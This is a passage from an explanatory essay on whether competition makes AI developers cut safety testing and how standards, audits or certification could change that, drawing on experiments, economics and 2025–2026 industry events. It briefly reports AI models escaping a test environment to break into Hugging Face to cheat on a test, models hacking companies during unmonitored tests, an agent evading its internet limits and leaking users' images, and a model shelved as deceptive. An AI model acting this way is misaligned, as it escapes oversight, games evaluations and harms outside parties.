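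The researchers looked for these patterns after the experiment, so another experiment needs to confirm them. They also caution that each choice depends on the whole history of the game, so the figures do not isolate the effect of one player's step on the next. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can show how people behave at different points in a race, but not whether they would have been more careful without a rival. Earlier contest experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, suggest that they might have been. People in those experiments took more risk when it improved their relative standing and when their chance of winning was low, although the effect varied with the details of the contest.

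The game differs from the AI industry in two ways that should have opposite effects on how careful companies are. Unlike the players, AI companies don't bear all the risk they create, which should make them less careful. But players also saw every unsafe step their rival took, whereas a company sees when a rival launches but usually has to guess which tests it skipped. Han received funding for the research from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding AI standards, though the paper's abstract reports that its registered predictions failed.

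### Scientists who race to publish

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and whose careers depend on the outcome of the competition. The team that publishes a shape first gets more of the credit. Biologists deposit the shapes in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that is unusually useful for research on competition because it scores every structure for quality. Hill and Stein combined three scores, which measure how fine the detail is, how well the model fits the experimental data and how many parts of the protein sit at implausible angles. They measured speed as the time between collecting the data and depositing the structure.

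They couldn't observe how much competition each scientist expected, so they began with how important a protein looked beforehand. From its type, its organism, its gene and the number of earlier papers about it, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the structure. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th:

- The important proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race between teams, against a base of about 6%.
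- Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, a saving of 11%.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

A fairly small saving in time therefore went with a considerable loss of quality. Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which predicts quality well, in case important proteins were simply harder to solve. The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared projects from the same laboratory, in case careless scientists were choosing the important ones. The quality gap fell to about 0.5 standard deviations, and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

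Another check used scientists with less reason to race. Publicly funded structural-genomics groups have the job of depositing structures for a wide variety of proteins, and only about 20% of these appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty explained the poor scores on important proteins, these groups' quality should have dropped just as much as other scientists' did, but it dropped less.

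Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They described projects to researchers in several fields and randomly varied how much competition each project faced. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. People do not always do what they say in surveys, but the answers are consistent with the archive. Together they are good evidence that competition caused the drop in quality.

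The prize for finishing first does not have to be enormous for competitors to rush. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier paper on the same field, found that the winners of these races got more attention, but the losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Similarly, an AI company that launches second keeps much of its market but may still hurry.

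Mistakes in a rushed protein structure are easier to repair than the harm from a rushed AI release. Later teams deposited better versions of most of the rushed structures, which eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Each replacement cost roughly $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate the total at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. They point out that a careful first attempt would have been cheaper. An AI company can also patch a model after release, but it cannot undo a cyberattack that the model has already helped carry out.

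Scientists still rushed even though anyone who opened the archive could see the quality scores. This is a small reason to doubt that disclosure alone would stop AI developers from rushing, although people who use a protein structure may have less to lose from a poor one than buyers of an AI system do.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Nobody has comparable quality scores for AI companies' safety tests. What outsiders mostly know about is time, and the best-documented cases concern OpenAI.

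In July 2024, a Washington Post investigation described how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which it had released that May. The tests were the first big chance to use OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework, its self-imposed rules on testing for catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the work said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers fitted the work into one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

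A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, however, said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team member said that the team had rehearsed so that it could start as soon as the model arrived, and had agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already checked version if the tests found anything alarming. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut corners and would allow more time in future. The critics themselves had expected GPT-4o to pass.

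According to both accounts, the launch date came first and the tests had to fit in before it. Why the date mattered so much is unclear. None of the people quoted attributed it to a particular rival, and a company without competitors might also announce a date and then resist moving it. Competition is a plausible cause, but the evidence shows only that the company faced competition, not that this was why it held to the date.

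In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to assess o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the story, says the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the tests. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One person testing the model called the approach "reckless", a remark repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

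OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That may be true. OpenAI was also improving its models more often than before, sometimes without a major new training run, so if it had spent six months testing each one, its releases would have fallen far behind its research.

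Automation resolves only part of the complaint, though. To find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can first fine-tune it, giving it extra training on the subject to approximate what a determined attacker might do. OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind, but the Financial Times found that it had run them only on older, less capable models. The newspaper's sources also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested an unfinished version of a model rather than the one it released. OpenAI said the two were almost identical.

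METR, the outside evaluator, said it too had "relatively little time" with o3, and less than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. METR's statement supports the Financial Times's reporting without relying on its anonymous sources, but it does not show OpenAI's motive.

The o3 case provides stronger evidence of motive than the GPT-4o case because people involved in the work named the competitors they believed OpenAI was chasing. But they were giving their view of decisions that other people made, and nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested o3 if Google had been a year behind.

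### Models released before their safety reports

Companies can also run their tests and publish the results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report, called a model card, about three weeks later. Google said that it had tested the model and that the first release was experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

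These delays are weak evidence of how carefully the companies tested their models, but they kept customers and rivals from checking that testing when it would have affected their decisions. Competition might explain why the model cards came out after the launches, because launching a model attracts customers and publishing a model card attracts very few. But none of the companies gave that reason, and an understaffed or indifferent safety team would produce the same delay.

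### Safety rules with a clause about rivals

Some company policies refer to competitors explicitly. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times's story. The company wrote in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

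OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for lowering the company's own requirements in response to a rival's release. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has made such a release. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

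OpenAI reasons that its safeguards do less good once a rival offers an equally capable model without protection. Suppose the safeguards would stop ten attacks a year if no other model could help the attackers. With the rival's model available, the attackers behind nine of them might switch to it, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop only one attack. The safeguards would still slow OpenAI down and annoy its legitimate customers.

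This is a respectable argument, but it is also a written plan to do what players in the race game did and respond to a rival's unsafe step with a less safe one. The requirement to keep safeguards ahead of the rival's is weak if the rival has none. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes critics of the revision, including Max Tegmark.

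Competition's role is clear in this case, because a rival's conduct triggers the clause. But the clause only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards, and a company may keep such a permission for years without using it. The clause is evidence of how OpenAI expected to respond to a careless rival.

Anthropic made a more drastic change in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to pause training if the company could not put the required safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. Version 3 dropped this as a unilateral commitment and separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended to the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

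The new version also added commitments, including regular public reports on risk. It still calls for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, but a company in second place would have no such duty. A leader that delays in this way resembles the careful leader in Armstrong and his co-authors' model.

This is the clearest case of a company naming competition as a reason for weakening a safety rule, but Anthropic also gave other reasons. It said that its tests often gave no clear answer about whether a model had become dangerous, and that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for. Both problems would have made the old promise hard to keep even with fewer rivals. Unlike skipping a test, weakening a promise removes a restraint that might have mattered later, so its effect depends on what Anthropic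 does when it next has a reason to pause.

### Pauses and a shelved model

In the second half of 2026, the two companies slowed down several times. (OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 in June was a different matter, since the government requested it, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.)

The first slowdown followed an accident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal test. In August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also began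 to monitor far more of its internal work, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A second reason for the slowdown was a new model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. The April 2025 version of the framework calls for a halt to development at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra projects and let others continue under its strictest security rules. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether the halt applies to a model that only might have reached that level, and on whether the new rules count as adequate safeguards. At the start of September, the company still said that an upcoming model needed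 more protection before launch, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September.

The delay was therefore real but fairly short, and it doesn't show that safety work was in good order beforehand. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks companies often run new models internally with safeguards off and too little red-teaming. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the break-in. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without their usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests.

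The race is not clearly to blame for this. The models didn't refuse because testers have to remove some safeguards to find out the worst a model can do, and the Preparedness Framework tells OpenAI's testers to use a version that hardly ever refuses. Haste may have been part of the reason nobody was watching the models closely enough, although Chan did not connect it to any particular incident.

Several pressures other than conscience could have led OpenAI to pause. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced the pause just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down. In September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described resignations and public warnings from former researchers, and a shortage of computing power that made OpenAI stop accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.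 In terms of the two-firm game, the break-in had made an accident more damaging to OpenAI, because the victims were other companies, OpenAI had to explain itself to the public, and politicians were taking an interest.

OpenAI paused training again in September after another escape. An AI agent working on a search task had found a gap in its internet restrictions, used public chatbot services and leaked users' images, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic, which in February had given up its promise to slow down voluntarily, said that it had postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by six weeks and that no accident had prompted the delay. If that is true, it is the closest recorded case to a company slowing down of its own accord.

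The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a case of safety testing working as intended. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story of 28 September, relayed the Wall Street Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A simple version of the race-to-market argument would not predict that OpenAI would hold the model back despite having strong rivals and a launch plan.

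The case is a limited test of the argument, however, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Businesses that let AI agents work on their files and accounts would soon notice, and many would leave. A flaw that hurt only outsiders, such as helping users build a biological weapon, would have been a harder test. Shelving the model was also easier because OpenAI was only weeks from releasing a better one, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

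OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said in November that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI has the best information on this, but it also has reasons to appear careful. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) explained that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. Investors who might worry about another Hugging Face incident would welcome OpenAI's statement, but they also want steadily better models to justify the share price. Mills reports that critics think the money at stake will always outweigh the case for slowing down. The shelved model is a counterexample, though the critics may still be right about most releases.

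According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, said that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They said this at the end of November, when they proposed common safety standards, partly so that cautious companies would not fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the same argument. Altman and Brockman did not quantify the disadvantage, and a company that has just slowed down has an obvious interest in slowing its rivals too.

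## How could a common standard reverse the incentive?

In the two-firm game, a firm profits from skipping the tests because it reaches the market first. Under an approval rule, a firm that skips them cannot sell its product. When both firms run the tests in the ordinary way, they pass on the same day and earn 60 each.

A firm can still get ahead of its rival by passing the tests sooner. Suppose spending an extra 10 on safety engineering, for example on fixing flaws before testing or on software that runs the tests faster, lets it pass before a rival that doesn't spend the money. The table shows what each firm earns after paying for the engineering.

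| | Rival spends 10 | Rival spends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm spends 10** | 50 | 90 |
| **Firm spends nothing** | 20 | 60 |

A firm that spends earns 90 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 50 instead of 20 if its rival spends too. Spending gains it 30 in both cases, so both firms spend and earn 50 each. They are still in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would have 10 more if neither had spent anything, but now they compete over passing the tests. Getting ahead of the rival is still worth 40, so each firm will spend up to 40 on whatever gets it ahead.

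Both firms also do better than they did without the rule, when they skipped the tests and earned 45 each. A company might therefore ask for a rule that binds itself, as OpenAI did in November, without any special concern for the public. But the firms benefit only if competing to pass first doesn't take too much engineering. If it took 20 of engineering instead of 10, they would earn 40 each and would rather have no rule.

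### When a firm can cheat

The example so far assumes that nobody can sell an untested model. In practice, a firm might skip some of the tests or misreport the results. Let c be the chance that the regulator catches the firm doing this. If it does, the regulator blocks the model until the firm has tested it properly, so the firm comes second and earns 20. If it doesn't, the firm earns 85, as before.

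Leave the extra engineering aside for a moment and start with both firms testing and earning 60. Skipping is worth

85(1 − c) + 20c = 85 − 65c,

which is less than 60 once c exceeds 25/65, or about 38%. The threshold is the same if the rival skips too, provided that the firms share the market when the regulator catches both. A regulator that also fines offenders 60 needs only a 20% chance of catching them. One that can't block a model, and can only fine its maker afterwards, would need a fine of 65 to get the same effect as blocking.

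The contest to pass first makes cheating more tempting. When both firms spend 10 on engineering, each earns 50 if both are honest, but a firm that cheats saves the 10 and also finishes first. To deter cheating, the chance of detection then has to exceed 35/65, or about 54%. The regulator therefore has to inspect firms more closely when they compete harder to pass.

Economists' models of quality standards usually assume that every firm complies. *Minimum quality standard regulation*, a journal article that questions this assumption, cites two industries in which many firms did not. About 20% of child care centers broke rules such as the limit on group size, often by a wide margin, and an estimated 27% of California's nursing homes fell short of minimum staffing levels by 2003. Inspectors can check group sizes and staffing levels by counting people, which is much easier than checking whether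 a company tested an AI model properly.

### Why buyers may not reward safety by themselves

An approval rule works in the two-firm game even if buyers don't care about safety. If buyers did care, and could tell which model was safer, firms might compete on safety without any rule. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why such competition can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't.

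Akerlof's example is used cars. Suppose their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so every car has the same price. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so no car is sold.

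A minimum standard can revive such a market. If the law bars cars of quality below 1, the remaining cars have an average quality of 1.5 and are worth 2.25 to a buyer, while even the owner of the best one will accept 2. But nobody can then sell a car from the worse half, even though buyers would have been willing to buy one at a price that reflected its quality. Leland found in a 1979 article on licensing that declining quality is a general problem in markets like this, and that minimum standards improve matters in a number of cases but are not usually the ideal remedy. Metzger, replying in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the problem is general but denied that it justifies a standard on its own. A standard can leave people worse off, depending on the costs of supplying quality.

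In AI, the hidden fault is inadequate testing. A company that tests thoroughly improves the reputation of AI models in general, and its careless rivals share the benefit. Akerlof also lists remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Brand names matter in AI because frontier developers are few and well known, and a customer who has a bad experience with one can punish it by leaving.

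However, a good reputation protects quality only if it earns the firm something. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, shows that firms competing for market share can drive prices so low that high quality no longer earns a premium, which removes the reason to supply it. Kranton suggests that industry associations can then keep quality up. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, likewise found that sellers may gain by setting and enforcing a standard among themselves, and that they have more reason to do so when there are few of them and monitoring is cheap. There are few frontier developers, but monitoring them is probably not cheap. Leland warns that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, presumably because a high standard keeps newcomers out.

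In Akerlof's example, a bad car hurts the person who buys it. Some AI failures also hurt the buyer, such as when an agent deletes its customer's files. For those failures, a trustworthy certificate might be enough, and buyers could still choose a cheap, uncertified product. Healthcare Economist, a blog, reports that Leland thought certification would probably be better than compulsory licensing even where licensing helps. But when a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims are strangers. A buyer who knew about the danger might still choose the cheaper model, so a certificate that buyers can ignore will not solve the problem.

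The same distinction limits a more recent argument against standards. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), the economist Jonathan Berk argues that consumers are better off without standards, which reduce competition and push prices up. Without them, he argues, prices fall to reflect the risk of meeting a charlatan. That may be a fair bargain for someone choosing a financial adviser, but a lower price for a chatbot does not compensate people who never bought it for the risk they bear.

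### What a minimum does to the best firms

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found that a minimum standard can lead even companies that already exceed it to improve their products. When the standard forces low-quality sellers to improve, their products become more like those of the high-quality sellers, so the two groups compete harder on price. The high-quality sellers then improve their own products to stay distinct. The quality gap still ends up smaller than before, so prices fall relative to quality, more people buy, and every buyer gets a better product. Ronnen thinks the case for a standard is even stronger for safety products, because they also benefit people other than the buyer.

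Ronnen's result is the closest the theory comes to a standard that makes leading firms compete on safety, but it depends on two conditions. Buyers must be able to see differences in quality, and firms must compete on price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild standard lowers total welfare when firms instead decide how much to produce and let the price follow. AI companies do some of each. They undercut one another's prices, but they also commit to data centers years ahead and can run short of capacity, as OpenAI did in September. Ronnen's result is therefore encouraging but can't settle what would happen in AI.

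### How approval can enlarge the market

Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, has studied a different benefit of approval rules, which is that they make firms produce information. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a product whose exact quality nobody knows, including its maker. The firm and the regulator both learn from experiments that either succeed or fail.

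Suppose a product's record so far is equivalent to 3 successes in 10 trials, so its estimated quality is 30%. The firm would be willing to sell it, but the regulator requires at least 32%, so the firm has to run another experiment. A success raises the estimate to 4 in 11, or 36%, and the regulator approves the product. A failure lowers it to 3 in 11, or 27%, and the firm must either try again or withdraw. Without the rule, the firm would have had no reason to pay for more experiments. The firm and the regulator disagree only about how good the product must be, and that disagreement leads to evidence that everyone can use.

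Buyers then face less uncertainty. In the second half of the model, they try one product at a time and switch when another looks better. Carpenter and his co-authors show that reducing this uncertainty makes buyers use more products and switch to better ones more readily, even if approval hardly changes average quality and buyers don't mind risk.

In the two-firm game, an effect like this would increase the firms' combined sales. If approval raised them from 120 to 150, each firm would earn 75 minus 10 for engineering, or 65, compared with 60 when both simply tested. How much AI customers respond to certification is an empirical question, and the answer matters more for a voluntary certificate than for an approval rule.

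Carpenter and colleagues say that their model leaves out many of the costs of approval. It also has only one firm dealing with the regulator at a time, so it can't show how approval affects a race. Finally, it assumes that experiments are "unbiased and non-anticipable", meaning that a firm can't slant them or prepare for them, which is a strong assumption for AI tests.

### Do strict rules make firms innovate?

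The Future of Life Institute predicts that companies will innovate to meet its tiers. Michael Porter, a business economist at Harvard, made a similar prediction about pollution in 1991, when most economists thought that a rule forcing firms to clean up must reduce their profits. Porter argued that strict but well-designed rules can prompt innovations that repay some or all of the cost of complying. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, separate the claim into three parts:

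- In the weak version, well-designed regulation leads to innovation.
- In the strong version, the innovation often more than pays for the cost of the regulation.
- In the narrow version, flexible rules encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a method.

Firms may fail to make a profitable change unless a law requires it. Porter rejected the "Panglossian belief that firms always make optimal choices". Managers may be cautious, set in their ways, or inclined to put off an investment whose costs come now and whose benefits come later. Other economists have since found explanations that don't assume that managers make mistakes. For instance, if rivals can copy part of what a firm learns from its research, each firm does too little research, and a rule that makes them all adopt cleaner technology can leave them all richer. The two-firm game has the same structure. Both firms knowingly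 skip their tests and earn 45 each, and a rule requiring the tests raises their earnings to 50 each.

There is fairly good evidence that environmental regulation encourages innovation. Ambec and his co-authors describe a 1997 study by Jaffe and Palmer in which a 1% rise in pollution control costs was associated with a 0.15% rise in research spending, but no significant change in the number of patents. Later studies that counted only environmental patents did find an increase. *Revisiting the Porter Hypothesis*, which pooled 58 papers, found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. It supports flexible rules but found that traditional command-and-control regulation had the most consistent effect, so the case for flexibility is less clear-cut than Porter made it.

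It is much less clear whether firms end up more profitable or productive. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018), a meta-analysis of 103 publications, describes little consensus on how far such innovations pay for themselves. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, calls the evidence on the hypothesis inconclusive so far.

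The standards-as-advantage argument depends only on something like the weak version, because it compares a regulated race with an unregulated one and does not require safety to be free. Two older findings in the review by Ambec and colleagues show how innovation can go wrong under regulation. American air pollution rules in the 1970s were stricter for new equipment than for old, and electric utilities kept their old equipment running longer. An AI rule that covered only new models could similarly keep customers on older, less safe ones. American paper mills, facing stricter air and water rules, moved investment from productivity to pollution control. A similar shift in AI would slow progress in capability, which sceptics of regulation would consider a drawback and some supporters would consider the purpose of the rules.

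Pollution also differs from AI risk in that an inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, and so can check that a power company's cheaper method of cutting emissions works. An AI company that finds a cheaper way to pass a test may not have made its model safer.

### Passing without being safe

Suppose a firm in the two-firm game could pass just as early by spending 3 on training its model to do well on the test, instead of 10 on real safety engineering, but the model would be as accident-prone as an untested one. The firm would save 7 but expect to lose 15 to accidents, so it still chooses the engineering.

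Now suppose accidents mostly harm outsiders, and the firm expects to lose only 2 from them. It games the test, because that costs 5 in total, including those losses, while the engineering costs 10. In this example, an approval rule with a weak test works only if accidents cost the firm at least 7. Firms already have their own reasons to avoid accidents that hurt their customers, so the rule is needed mainly to prevent harm to outsiders, which is where it is least reliable.

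A regulator can make tests harder to game by keeping some of them secret, changing them often, and running them on the version that the company will sell. Testing that version would address one of the complaints about OpenAI's tests in 2025.

Certifiers can come under the same pressure as the firms they test. Passing first is worth 40 to a firm, so it would pay well for a quick and friendly examination. If firms choose their certifier and pay its fees, a certifier that takes six months will lose clients to one that takes three, and the certifiers will end up racing instead of the developers. Dean Ball's proposal for private certifiers includes government oversight, which would help if the government were willing to close down a lax certifier. Akerlof noted that a certifying body has to be credible to be useful. Once a lax certifier is in business, buyers can't judge the quality of certificates,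 just as they can't judge the quality of the products.

### More safety spending and a faster race

A government could make companies spend a fixed share of their resources on safety instead of making them pass a test. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calculates what would happen if every company had to devote more of its computing power to safety research but could still choose its own speed. The first row of the table shows Gan's baseline race between three companies.

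| Share for safety | Share for capability research | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Compulsory spending of 25% lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points, but it also makes the companies speed up. Once safety research has made their AI less dangerous, a month's delay removes less risk, so they have less reason to accept it. Gan gets a similar result when safety research becomes more productive instead of more plentiful. A 25% improvement would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their old speed, but they race faster, so it falls only to 66%. Across the cases with better safety research, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

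The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The starting figure of 75% comes from a scenario, and the model assumes that companies earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff. In the last row, companies therefore put every remaining chip into research, which no real company could afford to do.

Gan applies the calculation to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which doesn't mention speed. In the model, the accord could make the companies safer but wouldn't slow them down, even if its controls were written into law.

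A rule requiring approval for sales would leave a similar gap. Much of the danger in Gan's model comes from training more capable AI and using it for research inside the company, and a company would not need approval for a model it doesn't sell. To address this danger, a rule would have to cover training or internal use, as the Future of Life Institute's upper tiers do.

### When the standard is too strict for the risk

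Going fast is sometimes the right choice. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled a race in which developers are either careful or careless. Careless developers move faster but risk a disaster in which they lose everything they have earned. When the prize for winning is large, the outcome depends on the size of that risk. The table shows the case in which careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones.

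| Chance of disaster for a careless winner | What developers tend to do | What would earn them most as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Take risks | Taking risks |
| 33% to 78% | Take risks | Being careful |
| Above 78% | Be careful | Being careful |

Careless developers reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as careful ones but keep it with probability 1 − p. They do worse as a group when 1.5(1 − p) is less than 1, so the lower threshold is p = 1/3. The upper threshold is much higher because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one. If careless developers are s times as fast, the thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). A race makes developers less careful than they would like to be only when p is between these thresholds.

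Han and his co-authors then let careful developers give up some of their own speed to change a rival's. They could slow down a careless rival, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up a careful one by sharing knowledge or staff. In the middle range, penalties generally reduced carelessness more than rewards did, even when they slowed the punisher as much as the offender. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient even more. Below the lower threshold, however, highly effective penalties suppressed risk-taking that would have left developers better off, while rewards did not.

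Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when a technology's risk is unknown, and that strong penalties suit technologies known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products. In their model, other developers give the rewards and penalties, so applying it to a regulator takes some interpretation. An approval rule resembles the harshest possible penalty because it stops a careless developer completely. Ball's proposal to protect developers from some lawsuits if they accept certification is closer to a reward.

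The case for a penalty is also stronger than the model suggests, because in the model a disaster hurts only the developer who caused it. If a disaster also hurt the public, society would want developers to be careful at risks well below 33%, though how far below would depend on the harm.

A standard can also be so strict that firms won't compete to meet it. In the two-firm game, safety engineering always brought an early pass. If it succeeds only with probability q, spending the 10 has an expected benefit of 40q, so a firm will do it only when q is above 1/4. When a standard requires something that nobody knows how to do, as the institute's RT3 may, firms will either work on products it doesn't cover or spend their money on getting it changed.

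### The conditions for a standard to reverse the incentive

- **The rule covers every firm that could take the sale.** If one firm has to test and its rival doesn't, the rival still earns 85 by skipping and the careful firm still earns 20.
- **Passing first is worth more than it costs.** In the game, the first-mover advantage of 40 has to exceed the price of the engineering. For the firms themselves to prefer the rule, that price must also be below 15.
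- **Cheating is a bad bet.** The regulator must catch more than about 38% of firms that skip their tests, or about 54% if firms are also spending 10 to pass early. Fines on top of blocking lower both figures.
- **Firms believe they can pass.** Extra effort has to bring at least a one-in-four chance of passing early at the prices in the game.
- **Real safety is the cheapest way to pass.** Either the test must be hard to game, or accidents must cost the firm more than it saves by gaming it.
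- **The certifier loses more by passing a bad model than by failing a good client.** Otherwise firms will compete to find the most lenient one.
- **The rule reaches the dangerous activity.** If the danger lies in how fast companies develop AI or in how they use it internally, a rule about sales or safety budgets leaves much of the race in place.
- **The risk is high enough to justify the delay.** Harm to outsiders belongs in this calculation, and where the risk is small even after counting it, a strict rule holds up products that would have done more good than harm.

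## Do buyers reward certified safety?

In the two-firm game, passing the tests first was worth 40 because the law kept the slower firm's product off the market until it passed too. A voluntary certificate doesn't block uncertified competitors, so it benefits a developer only if customers prefer certified products, or if insurers, courts or governments treat certified developers better.

### The certificate AI companies already hold

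The best-known certificate in the industry is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international bodies published in December 2023. To earn it, a company must show a private auditor that it assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses them, documents its decisions, monitors performance and responds to problems. According to CEPA, a think tank, AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM held the certificate by mid-2026.

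An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company manages risk rather than testing its models. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page about Google's own certificate, notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A company doesn't need a new certificate for each model, so certification doesn't delay releases, but it also gives no advantage to the company that first makes a particular model safe. Anthropic was already certified when its Claude models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the models' usual monitoring.

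Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025. Any advantage this gave it over OpenAI was gone by mid-2026, when both companies had one. Once every serious bidder is certified, customers can require the certificate but can't use it to choose between bidders.

Some customers require their AI suppliers to show that they meet a standard. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires companies that supply it with AI systems to provide independent evidence that they meet its AI rules. They can pay for an assessment against those rules or submit an ISO 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing software checks a supplier's status before a deal can go ahead, so the certificate may decide whether a small chatbot company gets a contract. FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for authorising cloud services, plays a similar role for federal agencies.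 It mainly covers information security, though, so a service could satisfy it while running a model that gives dangerous answers.

### Did ISO 9000 pay?

ISO 42001 is too recent to have much of a financial record, but the ISO 9000 family of standards dates from the 1980s and also certifies a process, in this case a manufacturer's written procedures for keeping quality consistent. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) followed 554 listed American manufacturers that earned their first certificate between 1990 and 1997. It compared each one with an uncertified firm in the same industry that had been about as large and as profitable two years before the certificate.

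The table gives the difference between certified and uncertified firms in how much each measure changed from two years before certification to three years after. It covers the 147 firms with data for the whole period.

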